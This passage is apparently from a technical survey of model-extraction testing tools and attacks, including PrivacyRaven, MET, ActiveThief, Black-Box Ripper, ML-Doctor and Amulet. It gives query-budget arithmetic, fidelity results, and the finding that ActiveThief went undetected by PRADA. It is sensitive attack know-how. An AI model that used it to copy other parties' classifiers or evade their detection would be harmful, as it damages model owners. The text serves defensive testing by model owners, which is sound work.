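| Substitute input shape | (3, 1, 28, 28) | The same image size, with the channel before height and width |
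| Synthesizer | `copycat` | Labels existing images, as ART's CopycatCNN does |
| Substitute architecture | `FourLayerClassifier` | A small network included in the library |
| Substitute input size | 784 | 28 × 28 pixels in one row |
| Seed data | EMNIST training and test sets | Source of the queries and test images |

Creating the object runs the attack, so there is no separate call like ART's `extract()`.

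An earlier version appears in OpenMined's *PrivacyRaven*, a summary of a talk by Hussain. It uses 100 queries and a surrogate pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs. That network requires three colour channels, so the substitute input shape is (1, 3, 28, 28). The two shapes are easy to confuse, and a tester who changes the surrogate will probably need to change the shape too.

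Two hundred queries are enough to show that the code runs, but they provide only about 20 images per digit for training the surrogate. Using EMNIST helps the attacker because both datasets come from the same handwriting archive.

Image orientation is another possible problem. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021), which describes a later experiment with the same two data sets, reports that the results of a model inversion attack changed substantially with image orientation. One image that looked like a 4 was a 2 rotated 90 degrees. In an extraction test, an orientation error would be as easy to miss as a scaling mistake, but plotting a few queries before the attack would catch it.

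The library reports the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity. Trail of Bits illustrates the format with an example surrogate that has 80% accuracy and agrees with the victim on 900 of 1,000 inputs. These figures cannot be typical for MNIST, because if both came from the same test set, the victim's accuracy would have to be between 70% and 90%, and even simple MNIST networks usually exceed 95%.

The example supplies only EMNIST images for testing, so its scores probably measure performance on those images. To measure how well the surrogate copies the victim on the victim's normal inputs, an owner would need to calculate fidelity separately on held-out data from the victim's task.

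### Finished and unfinished attacks

Copycat is the one extraction method that the published examples show working from start to finish. suhacker1 listed ten papers whose attacks the library should add, with notes on the first four:

| Attack | Status in May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Needs retraining and subset sampling |
| PRADA | Needs a synthesizer |
| CloudLeak | Lacks some synthesizers |
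| ActiveThief | Needs retraining and subset sampling |

The other six papers include attacks on graph neural networks and on text services built on the language model BERT. The request excluded attacks that use confidence scores or explanations, or that need the victim's internals or side channels (indirect signals such as timing).

CloudLeak was the only one of the ten that the library had partly implemented. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, designed the attack to copy large image classifiers on commercial services with few queries. The attacker starts with a pre-trained network as the surrogate and then repeats four steps:

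1. Take a small set of images related to the victim's task.
2. Alter them slightly so that the surrogate misclassifies them, preferably with low confidence.
3. Ask the victim to classify the altered images.
4. Retrain the last layers of the surrogate on the answers.

The attacker can see the surrogate's gradients and uses them to compute the alterations, so the attack can work even when the victim returns only labels. In the original paper, the attacker could see either labels or confidence scores.

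The low-confidence images lie near the surrogate's decision boundary and, if the surrogate is already a fair copy, near the victim's. Yu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a linear classifier that has two input features. Its boundary is a straight line, so two points on it are enough to draw it. A label for a point far away shows only which side of the line it is on, so the attacker needs many such points to place the line accurately. Real image networks have curved boundaries in many more dimensions, but queries near them should still be more informative.

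Yu and colleagues compared five sources of queries: random images, three existing methods for making adversarial examples, and their own method, FeatureFool. FeatureFool alters an image until the network's internal representation of it is closer to that of an image from another class than to that of the original. They reported that CloudLeak needed about 3,000 queries, compared with about 66,000 for the original Copycat attack, with models of similar size.

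PrivacyRaven's version probably lacks much of this advantage. The missing synthesizers are not named in the request, but CloudLeak also depends on repeated retraining, and PrivacyRaven had no retraining phase. Random images, the simplest of the five sources, are close to what Copycat already uses. A tester should therefore not present its results as a test of the full CloudLeak attack.

By August 2021 the library also supported membership inference, which combines the surrogate's outputs with measurements of adversarial robustness (roughly, how much an input must change before its label changes). For model inversion, Trail of Bits had only a proof of concept without a stable programming interface. The proof of concept extracted a surrogate from an MNIST victim, then trained a second network to turn the surrogate's outputs back into images. Some reconstructed zeros were clear, but several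 other digits were ambiguous or looked like the wrong number.

The company also planned automatic tuning of attack settings, checks of differential privacy (a method that limits what a model reveals about any one training record) and attacks on generative models. The README still lists the automatic tuning and the differential privacy checks as future work.

### What a label-only test leaves out

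A test with labels alone is realistic for a service that returns nothing else. For a service that also returns scores, the test can greatly understate the risk. A logistic regression with one input shows why. Its confidence is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-6)}},$$

so the predicted class changes at $x=3$. With exact scores, two queries are enough to solve for both of its parameters, as in the attack by Tramèr's team on the Amazon model.

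With only labels, the attacker has to search for the point where the class changes. If that point lies between 0 and 8, each query can halve the range, and ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.008. More queries make the estimate more precise, but they can't reveal the weight of 2, because a model with $4x-12$ in place of $2x-6$ also changes class at 3 and gives the same label for every input.

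An attacker who only wants a surrogate that predicts the same classes may not need the lost information. But building the surrogate without it usually takes more queries, as Tramèr's team found when they withheld confidence scores. Trail of Bits warns that outputs beyond the label make attacks substantially more effective, and recommends that model owners return only labels where they can.

They also describe PrivacyRaven's results as worst-case analyses, which could mislead an owner because the conditions are worst for the attacker, who sees only labels. If the owner's service returns scores, a real attacker would have more information than the test used, so a successful attack is a serious warning, but a failed one is little reassurance. The owner can follow a label-only test with one that uses scores, such as ART's KnockoffNets with `use_probability=True`.

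A model that hides its scores is also open to attacks on its training data. *LoMime* (2026) describes an attack that extracts a surrogate from a label-only victim, then runs membership inference on the surrogate. The attacker extracts the surrogate once and can then test any number of records without querying the victim again. On data sets of purchases, locations and hospital records, the method matched the best existing label-only attacks, and its extraction took only about as many queries as those attacks would need to test 1% of the training records. PrivacyRaven's membership attack also begins with extraction, so its design is still relevant even though the code is old.

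### A project on hiatus

Trail of Bits' tool page, *PrivacyRaven*, still described the project as on hiatus in August 2026. The last code change recorded in Ecosyste.ms's December 2024 repository data was on 20 July 2023. Work had slowed well before then. Of the 190 commits (saved sets of changes) counted on RepositoryStats' *trailofbits / PrivacyRaven* page in January 2025, only five reached the main branch after the start of 2022. The page also listed 29 open issues and eight proposed code changes awaiting a decision.

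The code remains public under the Apache 2.0 licence, but installing it with current libraries will probably require some fixes. The example victim uses PyTorch Lightning, a library that manages training for PyTorch models. Lightning 2.0, released in March 2023, removed several options that older training scripts relied on, and PrivacyRaven has had almost no maintenance since.

The README's instructions to download the repository and run `poetry update` before `poetry install` may make this harder. Poetry manages a Python project's libraries, and `poetry update` selects the newest versions that the project's rules allow. If the repository includes a lock file, which records an older working set of versions, installing from that file without updating is safer. The tester will probably also need a Python version from around 2021. A container or separate machine keeps these old packages, and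 any security flaws in them, away from other work.

The MNIST example is a useful check after installation. If it fails, the problem is almost certainly in the setup, not in the tester's own query function. The repository has no numbered releases, and the pip package promised in the README had not appeared when the project stopped, so anyone who publishes results should record the exact commit.

ART is the easier choice for a new label-only test. Its CopycatCNN attack does nearly the same thing as PrivacyRaven's copycat example, and ART is more up to date.

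## MET: five attacks rebuilt and run on the same models

*Machine learning privacy* (Karafiát, 2021), a thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes the Model Extraction Tool (MET). MET reimplements five published attacks in working code, whereas PrivacyRaven's list of ten papers was mostly a plan that same year. Users can run the attacks on any model and data set they supply.

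Karafiát wrote MET because the attacks in different papers were very hard to compare. The tool is old, but its results are still useful because one person ran several attacks on the same victim models.

| Attack | Source of its queries | Answers the original version used |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | Random draw from a pool | Hard labels |
| Knockoff Nets | Random or adaptive draw from a pool | Confidence scores |
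| Jacobian-based augmentation | Altered copies of a few seed inputs | Hard labels |
| ActiveThief | Draw from a pool, guided by the surrogate | Hard labels or confidence scores |
| Black-Box Ripper | Images from a generator | Confidence scores |

ART also has Copycat and Knockoff Nets, but none of the other three.

### Jacobian-based augmentation

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a surrogate for making adversarial examples. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large data set. Querying the victim with random noise did not help, because surrogates trained on the answers failed to learn. The team therefore started from a few realistic inputs and altered them:

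1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Ask the victim to label every input in the set.
3. Train a surrogate on the labels.
4. Make one altered copy of each input, using the surrogate's gradients.
5. Add the copies to the set and return to step 2.

The Jacobian in the attack's name is the table of these gradients, which show how each of the surrogate's outputs changes with each input value. If $v(x)$ is the class the victim gives to input $x$, and $s_{v(x)}(x)$ is the surrogate's score for that class, the altered copy is

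$$x' = x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, s_{v(x)}(x)\big).$$

Suppose a leaf photograph has only two pixels, both with value 0.5, and the victim labels it rust. The surrogate's rust score rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. With a step size $\lambda$ of 0.1, the copy has pixel values 0.6 and 0.4. The formula uses only the sign of each gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

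The set doubles in every round. With $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds of augmentation, the victim has to label $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ inputs. For 100 seeds and ten rounds, that is

$$100\cdot 2^{10}=102{,}400.$$

Half of those queries come in the last round. The published algorithm labels the whole set in each round, so code that follows it literally without storing old answers would send 204,700 queries for the same 102,400 inputs. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the same 100 seeds allow only seven full rounds, which need 12,800 queries, because an eighth would bring the total to 25,600.

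*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) corrects the exponential growth with reservoir sampling, a way of picking a fixed number of items at random from a list. The set doubles for the first $\sigma$ rounds. After that, each round adds only $\kappa$ new inputs, and the total becomes

$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma}+\kappa\,(\rho-\sigma).$$

If the 100 seeds double for three rounds and each of the next seven rounds adds 400 inputs, the attack needs 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. The paper reports that the smaller training set did not significantly degrade the surrogate.

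Papernot and colleagues tested the original method on a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. The victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with their surrogate. When they used logistic-regression surrogates against models hosted by Amazon and Google, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. They had created all the victims in their own accounts. They write that the augmentation is meant to approximate the victim's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise the surrogate's accuracy.

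### ActiveThief's selection strategies

An attacker with a large pool of unlabelled photographs can use them unaltered, but has to choose which ones to send to the victim. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses methods from active learning, the study of how to train a model with as few labels as possible, to select them. The attack queries the victim for labels on a random starting batch and trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate predicts the class of every remaining photograph, and a selection strategy uses these predictions to choose the next batch to query. The attack then trains a new surrogate from scratch on all the victim's answers so far.

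Unlike the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets, this does not require the attacker to sort the pool into labelled groups. Pal and colleagues compared five strategies.

**Random.** This is the baseline, and it ignores the surrogate's predictions.

**Uncertainty.** The attack chooses the photographs whose surrogate scores $s_k$ have the highest entropy, $-\sum_k s_k\log s_k$. A leaf with scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.08, so the attack would query it before a leaf with scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which has an entropy of 0.39.

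The **K-center** attack queries photographs whose surrogate predictions are unlike those of any photograph already queried. Suppose it has queried two leaves, and the surrogate's scores for healthy, rust and mildew are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for one and (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) for the other. The candidates are leaf P, with scores (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and leaf Q, with scores (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). The squared distance to the nearer queried leaf is 0.285 for P and 0.98 for Q, so the attack queries Q, the only one of the four leaves that scores highest for mildew. It then includes Q among the queried leaves when it measures distances for its next choice.

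**DFAL** uses an existing method, DeepFool, to estimate how much each photograph would have to change before the surrogate classified it differently. It queries the victim with the photographs that need the smallest change, since they lie closest to the surrogate's decision boundary. DFAL alters photographs only to rank them and sends the originals, unlike CloudLeak, which sends altered images.

The strategy that combines DFAL and k-center first uses DFAL to shortlist as many photographs as the whole query budget allows. Because photographs near the boundary may be near-duplicates of one another, it then uses k-center to pick varied ones from the shortlist.

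In the following results, the victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns only labels, and the pool is 120,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet.

| Strategy | Fidelity, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 20,000 queries | Fidelity, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.75% | 71.38% | 76.82% |
| Uncertainty | 63.36% | 72.99% | 76.75% |
| K-center | 64.20% | 72.97% | 78.26% |
| DFAL | 62.49% | 71.52% | 77.00% |
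| DFAL and k-center | 61.52% | 73.47% | 78.36% |

At 20,000 queries, the best strategy beat random selection by only 2.1 percentage points, while increasing the budget to 30,000 queries added 5.4 points with random selection. Careful selection helped more on German traffic signs, where the combined strategy reached 84.29% at 20,000 queries, compared with 79.49% for random selection. The combined strategy came first in eight of the 15 image experiments (three data sets at five budgets each), k-center in five and DFAL in two.

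Each result also depends on how the attack divides its query budget. Pal and colleagues set aside 20% of the queries for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training, and spent 10% on the random starting batch. A budget of 20,000 therefore leaves 1,400 queries for each of ten rounds, and the final surrogate trains on 16,000 photographs. Because ActiveThief retrains the surrogate from scratch each round, it would process about six times as many training examples as an attack that trained once on the final 16,000, if every round ran for the same number of epochs. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 at a budget of 10,000 raised fidelity by less than one point on digits and by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

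Natural photographs are also harder for the victim's owner to recognise as an attack. Pal's team tested PRADA, a detection method that measures the distance from each query to the nearest earlier query with the same predicted class. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Jacobian-based augmentation disturbs the curve because it places each new input at a fixed step from an old one. For example, changing each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 always gives a distance of about 5.5. PRADA detected the augmentation attack after 210 queries on digits, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs, but did not detect ActiveThief in 30,000 queries.

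### Black-Box Ripper's generator search

ActiveThief can only choose among the photographs in its pool. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, considered an attacker whose images have little to do with the victim's task. The attacker first trains an image generator on these images, which the paper calls proxy data. A generator turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. A generator trained on vehicles won't normally produce a convincing leaf, but some of its images may still get a confident answer from a leaf classifier. The attack looks for them with an evolutionary search:

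1. Pick a target class, such as rust, and draw a population of random latent vectors.
2. Turn each vector into an image and query the victim.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from a perfect answer for the target class.
4. Stop if the best score is below a set threshold.
5. Otherwise keep the best few vectors, fill the rest of the population with copies of them, add random noise to the copies and return to step 2.

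For rust, the ideal output is (0, 1, 0). An image with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78 from it. An image with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a squared distance of 0.06, so the attack would keep its vector. The surrogate then trains on the selected images and the victim's confidence scores for them.

Hard labels remove most of the search's guidance. An image that the victim labels as rust would score 0, and every other image would score 2, however close it came to that label. The search could then do little more than try vectors until one happened to produce the right label.

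Bărbălău and colleagues describe their method as data-free, although its generator learns from real images, which can be quite unlike the victim's. In the main test, the victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy, and these proxy images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes. The team varied how many of those classes the attacker had.

| Proxy classes | Surrogate accuracy, Knockoff Nets | Surrogate accuracy, Black-Box Ripper |
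|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

Black-Box Ripper's advantage over Knockoff Nets grew from 4.5 points with 90 proxy classes to 33.5 with six. This is probably because Knockoff Nets can query the victim only with the proxy images themselves, and six CIFAR-100 classes contain just 3,000 training images (500 each), while Black-Box Ripper's generator can keep making new ones.

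The search uses many queries. Suppose the population is 30 and the ten best vectors survive each generation. If the code stores the survivors' scores, the first generation takes 30 queries and each later one takes 20. A search that stops after six later generations uses 150 queries to produce one training image. The original experiments set no query limit for either attack, and Bărbălău and colleagues say they wanted to maximise accuracy regardless of the number of queries.

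### A malware detector as the victim

MET's attacks treat the victim as a PyTorch module, an object that takes a tensor (an array) and returns another. The victim itself can be another kind of model. Karafiát's example is a malware detector made of decision trees, built with the LightGBM library.

The detector's data comes from EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows program files. The original release covers 1.1 million files (Anderson and Roth, 2018). The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 harmless and 300,000 unlabeled files, and the test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files. Anderson and Roth's LightGBM model, with default settings, outperformed MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw file.

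To make such a model look like a PyTorch module, the tester writes a thin wrapper. The following sketch shows the idea in plain PyTorch, without MET's own classes:

```python
import numpy as np
import torch

class MalwareVictim(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, booster):
        super().__init__()
        self.booster = booster                    # trained LightGBM model

    def forward(self, x):
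        features = x.detach().cpu().numpy()
        p = self.booster.predict(features)        # probability of malware
        scores = np.column_stack([1 - p, p])      # harmless, malicious
        return torch.tensor(scores, dtype=torch.float32, device=x.device)
```

LightGBM returns one probability per file, and the wrapper turns it into two columns so that the attack can treat the model as an ordinary two-class classifier. Gradients cannot pass through the wrapper, but none of the five attacks needs the victim's gradients. Jacobian-based augmentation and ActiveThief's DFAL strategy use the surrogate's gradients, and the surrogate in this example is a neural network.

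A neural surrogate suits the reconnaissance attacker described earlier because it has usable gradients. The output of a decision-tree model stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't show which change to a file would help.

The decision threshold and feature scaling in such a wrapper can both distort the results. Taking the larger of the two columns as the prediction sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5. If the real product flags only files above, say, 0.9, the wrapper has to use that threshold too, or the test will measure fidelity to a different detector from the one in use. Decision trees don't need scaled features, but neural networks usually train badly when one feature is a file size in the millions and another is a fraction. The surrogate should therefore do the scaling internally. If the tester scales the features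 before they reach the victim, the trees will compare the scaled values with thresholds meant for unscaled ones.

The 300,000 unlabelled samples would make a convenient query pool, but they would favour the attacker because they come from the same collection as the victim's training data. The example also lets the attacker send feature vectors directly, whereas an outsider who can only upload files would have to build a working program with the desired features. Some of the vectors that Jacobian-based augmentation produces may not correspond to any possible program.

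### How closely MET reproduced the papers

Karafiát checked the new implementations against published results. Two of them fell clearly short.

| Attack | Measure | Original paper | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief, k-center | Fidelity | 72.97% | 68.6% |
| Knockoff Nets, random sampling | Accuracy | About 71% | 61.2% |

For ActiveThief, the comparison uses the original paper's k-center result for CIFAR-10 at 20,000 queries. MET's version scored 4.4 points lower. In the original experiments, k-center beat random selection by only 1.6 points at this budget, so the choice of implementation made more difference than the choice of strategy. MET's k-center score is also 2.8 points below the original score for random selection, and a reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that k-center is worse than random selection.

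The gap may be larger than it looks. Pal and colleagues obtained their 72.97% with hard labels, while MET's replication may have used confidence scores, which give an attack more information. Karafiát does not say which it used.

Training details could account for several points. Pal and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 epochs in each round, stopped after 100 epochs without improvement, and kept the version that did best on the validation images. A reimplementation with shorter training or a different validation set could easily produce a weaker surrogate from the same queries. Fidelity also depends on the image pool, and was consistently worse when Pal's team replaced the ImageNet photographs with less varied ones from CIFAR-10.

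The ten-point shortfall for Knockoff Nets is in its simplest form, which picks photographs at random and trains on the victim model's answers. This form has no selection rule that could have been rebuilt incorrectly, so the difference probably comes from the models, the data or the training.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

A shared weakness in the training code matters less when all the attacks run on the same victim. Karafiát compared the attacks on one victim, a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 20,000 queries and two random seeds.

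| Attack | Fidelity at 20,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, best variant | 79.2% |
| Copycat | 78.3% |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 23.6% |

Black-Box Ripper had a different budget, so its scores do not belong in this ranking.

The best version of Knockoff Nets beat Copycat, the simplest of the five attacks, by 0.9 points in fidelity. If the test set was CIFAR-10's standard 10,000 images, that is a difference of about 90 images, and the choice of test images alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points. Two seeds are too few to show how much the scores vary between training runs. Picking the best of several Knockoff variants after seeing the results also slightly favors Knockoff Nets, since that variant may have been lucky. On this evidence, an owner has little reason to prefer Knockoff Nets to Copycat.

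The thesis concludes that the attacks perform similarly in black-box settings, where the attacker sees only the victim's answers. For attacks that query natural photographs, this agrees with Pal and colleagues, who found only small differences between strategies. It also fits the view in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that the attacker's data matters more than the choice of queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* notes that research on active learning reports more modest savings than research on extraction, although the two tasks are nearly the same. It recommends that researchers test attacks mainly where the attacker has almost no data (0 to 5%). A test with a large pool of varied photographs will show little difference between most attacks.

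Jacobian-based augmentation is the exception to the thesis's conclusion. Its surrogate agreed with the victim on 23.6% of images, while guessing would give about 10% in a ten-class problem. One likely reason is that its queries lack variety. If the attack starts from 100 photographs, its 20,000 queries are slightly altered copies of those 100, while Copycat uses images of 20,000 different scenes. Handwritten digits vary much less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so a small seed set covers them better.

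The augmentation attack wasn't designed for fidelity, so Pal's team measured transferability instead, using their own implementation and alterations of up to 0.25 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, the victim misclassified 82.61% of the adversarial examples from the augmentation attack's surrogate and 85.76% of those from ActiveThief with random selection. The gap was wider on digits, with 40.28% for the augmentation attack and 59.55% for ActiveThief with DFAL. Alterations this large can fool many models whatever the surrogate, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that the augmentation attack is good. But it does show that a surrogate's low fidelity doesn't mean the victim's risk from adversarial examples is low.

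### Scores, rounded scores and labels

MET lets the user choose what type of output the victim returns. The same model can therefore simulate a service that returns confidence scores or one that returns only the predicted class, and a model's owner can estimate how much protection they would gain by returning less information.

Pal and colleagues measured the effect of hard labels with a budget of 10,000 queries, using the best strategy for each data set:

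| Victim | Fidelity with labels | Fidelity with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.80% | 98.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.20% | 77.29% |
| Traffic signs | 72.71% | 86.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the scores added 13 points. In the same team's experiments, an attacker with labels alone needed about 30,000 queries to do as well as one with 10,000 sets of scores, so withholding the scores roughly tripled the number of queries this attack needed but did not prevent it. The output type also mattered much more than the selection strategy, so a comparison of two tools should use the same output type for both.

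Rounding the scores removes much less information than reducing them to a hard label. If a leaf has scores of 0.553, 0.312 and 0.135, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 (or 0.13), and no value moves by more than 0.005. A hard label moves the first value by 0.447. A surrogate learns from the difference between its own scores and the victim's, and early in training this difference is usually far larger than 0.005. Rounding to two places should therefore do little to stop the attacks in MET, though it would defeat an attack that solves equations for the victim's exact weights. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns most answers into hard labels and can leave a row of zeros when no class reaches 0.5.

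### How saved samples changed Black-Box Ripper's result

In Karafiát's tests, the optimized version of Black-Box Ripper, which uses the evolutionary search, at first reached a fidelity of 25.1%. This was barely better than Jacobian-based augmentation and suggested that the search was useless. Fidelity rose to 69.1% after Karafiát changed the implementation to save the samples it generated.

Saving images could help so much because each search in the published algorithm returns only its best image and uses the victim's answers to the others only to guide the search. In the earlier example, 150 queries produced one training image, so a budget of 20,000 would yield 133, even though the victim would have labelled all 20,000 images. The less confident answers may be particularly informative about the victim's decision boundaries. Saved images also let the surrogate train on the same answers for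 many epochs without new queries. The original experiments did not limit queries, so the attack could discard images and generate more, but under a fixed budget it cannot replace the queries it spent on discarded images.

The 44-point gain came from changing how the program stored its data, while the basic search stayed the same. A tester who had stopped at 25.1% might have reported that the victim resisted generator-based extraction, when the low score was mostly due to the code. The same doubt applies to the 23.6% for Jacobian-based augmentation, which had no comparable repair. Low scores generally deserve more suspicion than high ones, because a bug or a wasteful design can easily spoil an attack but will rarely produce a surrogate that agrees with the victim on fresh test images. Before relying on a low score, a tester can compare the number of distinct labelled inputs the surrogate trained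 on with the number of queries.

### Finding the code

The thesis page of the Stratosphere laboratory, which hosts the abstract, links to the university's record of the thesis but not to MET's code, so MET is a poor starting point for a new test. ART covers Copycat and Knockoff Nets, and Bărbălău and colleagues published code for Black-Box Ripper with their paper. Anyone who runs that code under a query budget should first check whether it keeps the samples it generates.

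## ML-Doctor, Amulet and PINCH: extraction tested across many models and beside other risks

MET ran several extraction attacks on one victim. ML-Doctor, Amulet and PINCH include fewer extraction attacks but test them on more models or alongside other risks. ML-Doctor tests model stealing alongside three privacy attacks. Amulet measures how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another. PINCH repeats its attacks across architectures, data sets and hardware.

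| Framework | Extraction attacks | What the user supplies | Measures | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Doctor | One, which trains a surrogate on confidence scores | A model and its training data | Accuracy, fidelity | Public, non-commercial use only |
| Amulet | One, which also trains a surrogate | A PyTorch model | Accuracy, fidelity, correct fidelity | Public package |
| PINCH | Knockoff Nets and two side-channel attacks | A scenario description | Fidelity, or match with the true architecture | No link in the paper |

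### ML-Doctor: stealing beside three privacy attacks

*ML-Doctor*, a paper at USENIX Security 2022, examines how different attacks on the same model relate to one another. Besides model stealing, the framework covers membership inference, model inversion and attribute inference. Attribute inference uses a network's internal values to predict something unrelated to its task, such as a person's race when the network estimates age.

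The user has to supply both the model and its training data, partly because a membership test requires knowing which records the model was trained on. This suits an owner about to deploy a model, but not a tester who can reach it only through a web service.

For the stealing test, the team split each data set into four equal parts. One part trained the victim and another tested it. The attack then had four steps:

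1. Take the attacker's images. In the "shadow" setting these are one of the unused quarters. In the "partial" setting they are 70% of the victim's own training images.
2. Query the victim and record its confidence scores.
3. Train a surrogate with the victim's architecture for 50 epochs, minimising the squared difference between the two models' scores.
4. Measure accuracy and fidelity on the victim's test images.

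Both settings are generous to the attacker, who has data from the victim's distribution, full scores and the right architecture.

The 20 victims (five architectures on four data sets) all took images of 32 × 32 pixels. Fidelity to a ResNet-18 was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST but only 52.4% on STL10, a set of animal and vehicle images. The second figure is identical to that victim's test accuracy, so it may be an error. Still, fidelity on STL10 was also low for two other architectures, at 66% and 59%.

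ML-Doctor attributes the gap to data complexity, arguing that an attacker struggles to collect queries as varied as a complex training set, and that victim models overfit such data, memorising examples the attacker doesn't have. But the query budgets also differed, since a quarter of Fashion-MNIST is 17,500 images and a quarter of STL10 is 3,250. The budget can't be the whole explanation, because a small network trained on CelebA (faces sorted into eight classes) was harder to copy than one trained on UTKFace (faces sorted into four), even though the CelebA attacker had about nine times as many images. Fidelity was 80.3% for CelebA and 90.7% for UTKFace.

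The evidence on overfitting has a similar weakness. The team measured overfitting as training accuracy minus test accuracy, and all 20 victims had a training accuracy of 100%. An "overfit" victim is therefore just one with low test accuracy, and the comparison can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of a hard task. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the length of training. As training on UTKFace and CelebA increased from 10 to 100 epochs, membership inference became more effective and model stealing became less effective.

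Victims that were more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be harder to steal (correlation −0.821). An owner who reduces overfitting to protect the training data may therefore make the model easier to copy.

The team tested this kind of trade-off with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise to provide differential privacy. The results below are for the small network, the shadow setting and the first of two privacy levels. Random guessing would score 50% in the membership test.

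| Data set | Victim accuracy, before and after | Membership inference accuracy, before and after | Fidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 70.6%, 65.4% | 64.5%, 50.0% | 80.3%, 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3%, 83.0% | 55.9%, 50.0% | 93.2%, 92.8% |
| STL10 | 51.6%, 34.7% | 77.4%, 50.1% | 66.3%, 50.1% |
| UTKFace | 81.8%, 69.8% | 62.6%, 50.0% | 90.7%, 84.5% |

DP-SGD reduced membership inference to guessing on all four data sets, but fidelity rose only on CelebA. It fell on STL10 and UTKFace, where the victims also lost 17 and 12 points of accuracy respectively. Fidelity should have risen on all four if overfitting were the main obstacle to stealing, so the link between the two is probably real but too weak to predict what a given defence will do. In the other defence, knowledge distillation, the owner trains a smaller model on the first model's outputs and deploys that instead.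 This mostly changed fidelity by less than five points.

The public *ML-Doctor* repository contains demo code, according to its README. The command `python demo.py --attack_type 3 --dataset_name STL10` runs the stealing attack on STL10, one of the four built-in data sets. Testers have to write their own code to load other data, and edit the main function to switch between the shadow and partial settings. The licence allows free use only for non-commercial purposes, so a company needs a separate agreement. The research group's own repository may have a newer version, so it is worth checking before starting.

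### Amulet: the side effects of a defence

ML-Doctor's CelebA result is an example of an unintended interaction, the term Waheed, Duddu and colleagues (2025) use in *AMULET* for cases where a defence against one risk changes the model's exposure to another. They surveyed 11 earlier libraries, including ML-Doctor and ART, found none that could test such interactions across security, privacy and fairness, and built Amulet to test them. Aalto SSG (2026), one of the research groups behind Amulet, reports that Intel helped fund the work.

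Amulet groups its code by risk. Each risk has its own attacks, defences and metrics, and the import paths all follow one pattern:

```
amulet.<risk>.attacks.<attack>
amulet.<risk>.defenses.<defense>
amulet.<risk>.metrics.<metric>
```

The user creates an attack or defence as an object with its settings, then runs it with a function call. An attack's output goes straight into the metrics for the same risk. Since almost every attack and defence takes a PyTorch model as input, the user can apply a defence against one risk and then run an attack for another. The original design had eight risks, seven attacks and six defences.

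Extraction comes under "unauthorized model ownership". The only attack in this category trains a surrogate on the victim's outputs, following Tramèr et al. The two defences, watermarking and dataset inference, help an owner prove that a suspect model is a copy, but are not meant to make copying harder.

A PyTorch wrapper could probably make a remote service usable as the victim, like the malware detector in MET. But many of Amulet's defences retrain the victim, which requires access to the model and its data.

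#### Outlier removal and extraction

One published experiment pairs extraction with outlier removal, a defence against poisoned training data. The defence estimates how much each training record helps the model's predictions on held-out data, discards the least helpful records and retrains the model. Waheed and colleagues extracted a surrogate from the original model, then from models retrained after removing 10% to 40% of the records. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

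| Records removed | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 84.7% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.3% | 84.1% |
| 30% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 83.8% |
| 40% | 70.5% | 71.6% | 83.6% |

Removing 40% of the records lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 13 points, but lowered the stolen model's fidelity to it by only three. The attacker got a worse classifier only because the original was worse.

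Waheed's team conclude that outlier removal has no meaningful effect on extraction. They generally treat changes below five percentage points as insignificant. This threshold may be sensible in practice, but it can hide small effects. On Fashion-MNIST, fidelity fell from 92.9% to 88.8%, a drop of about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

#### Two versions of correct fidelity

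Amulet also reports correct fidelity, which Waheed's team define as how often the two models are right when they agree:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)=y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)]}.$$

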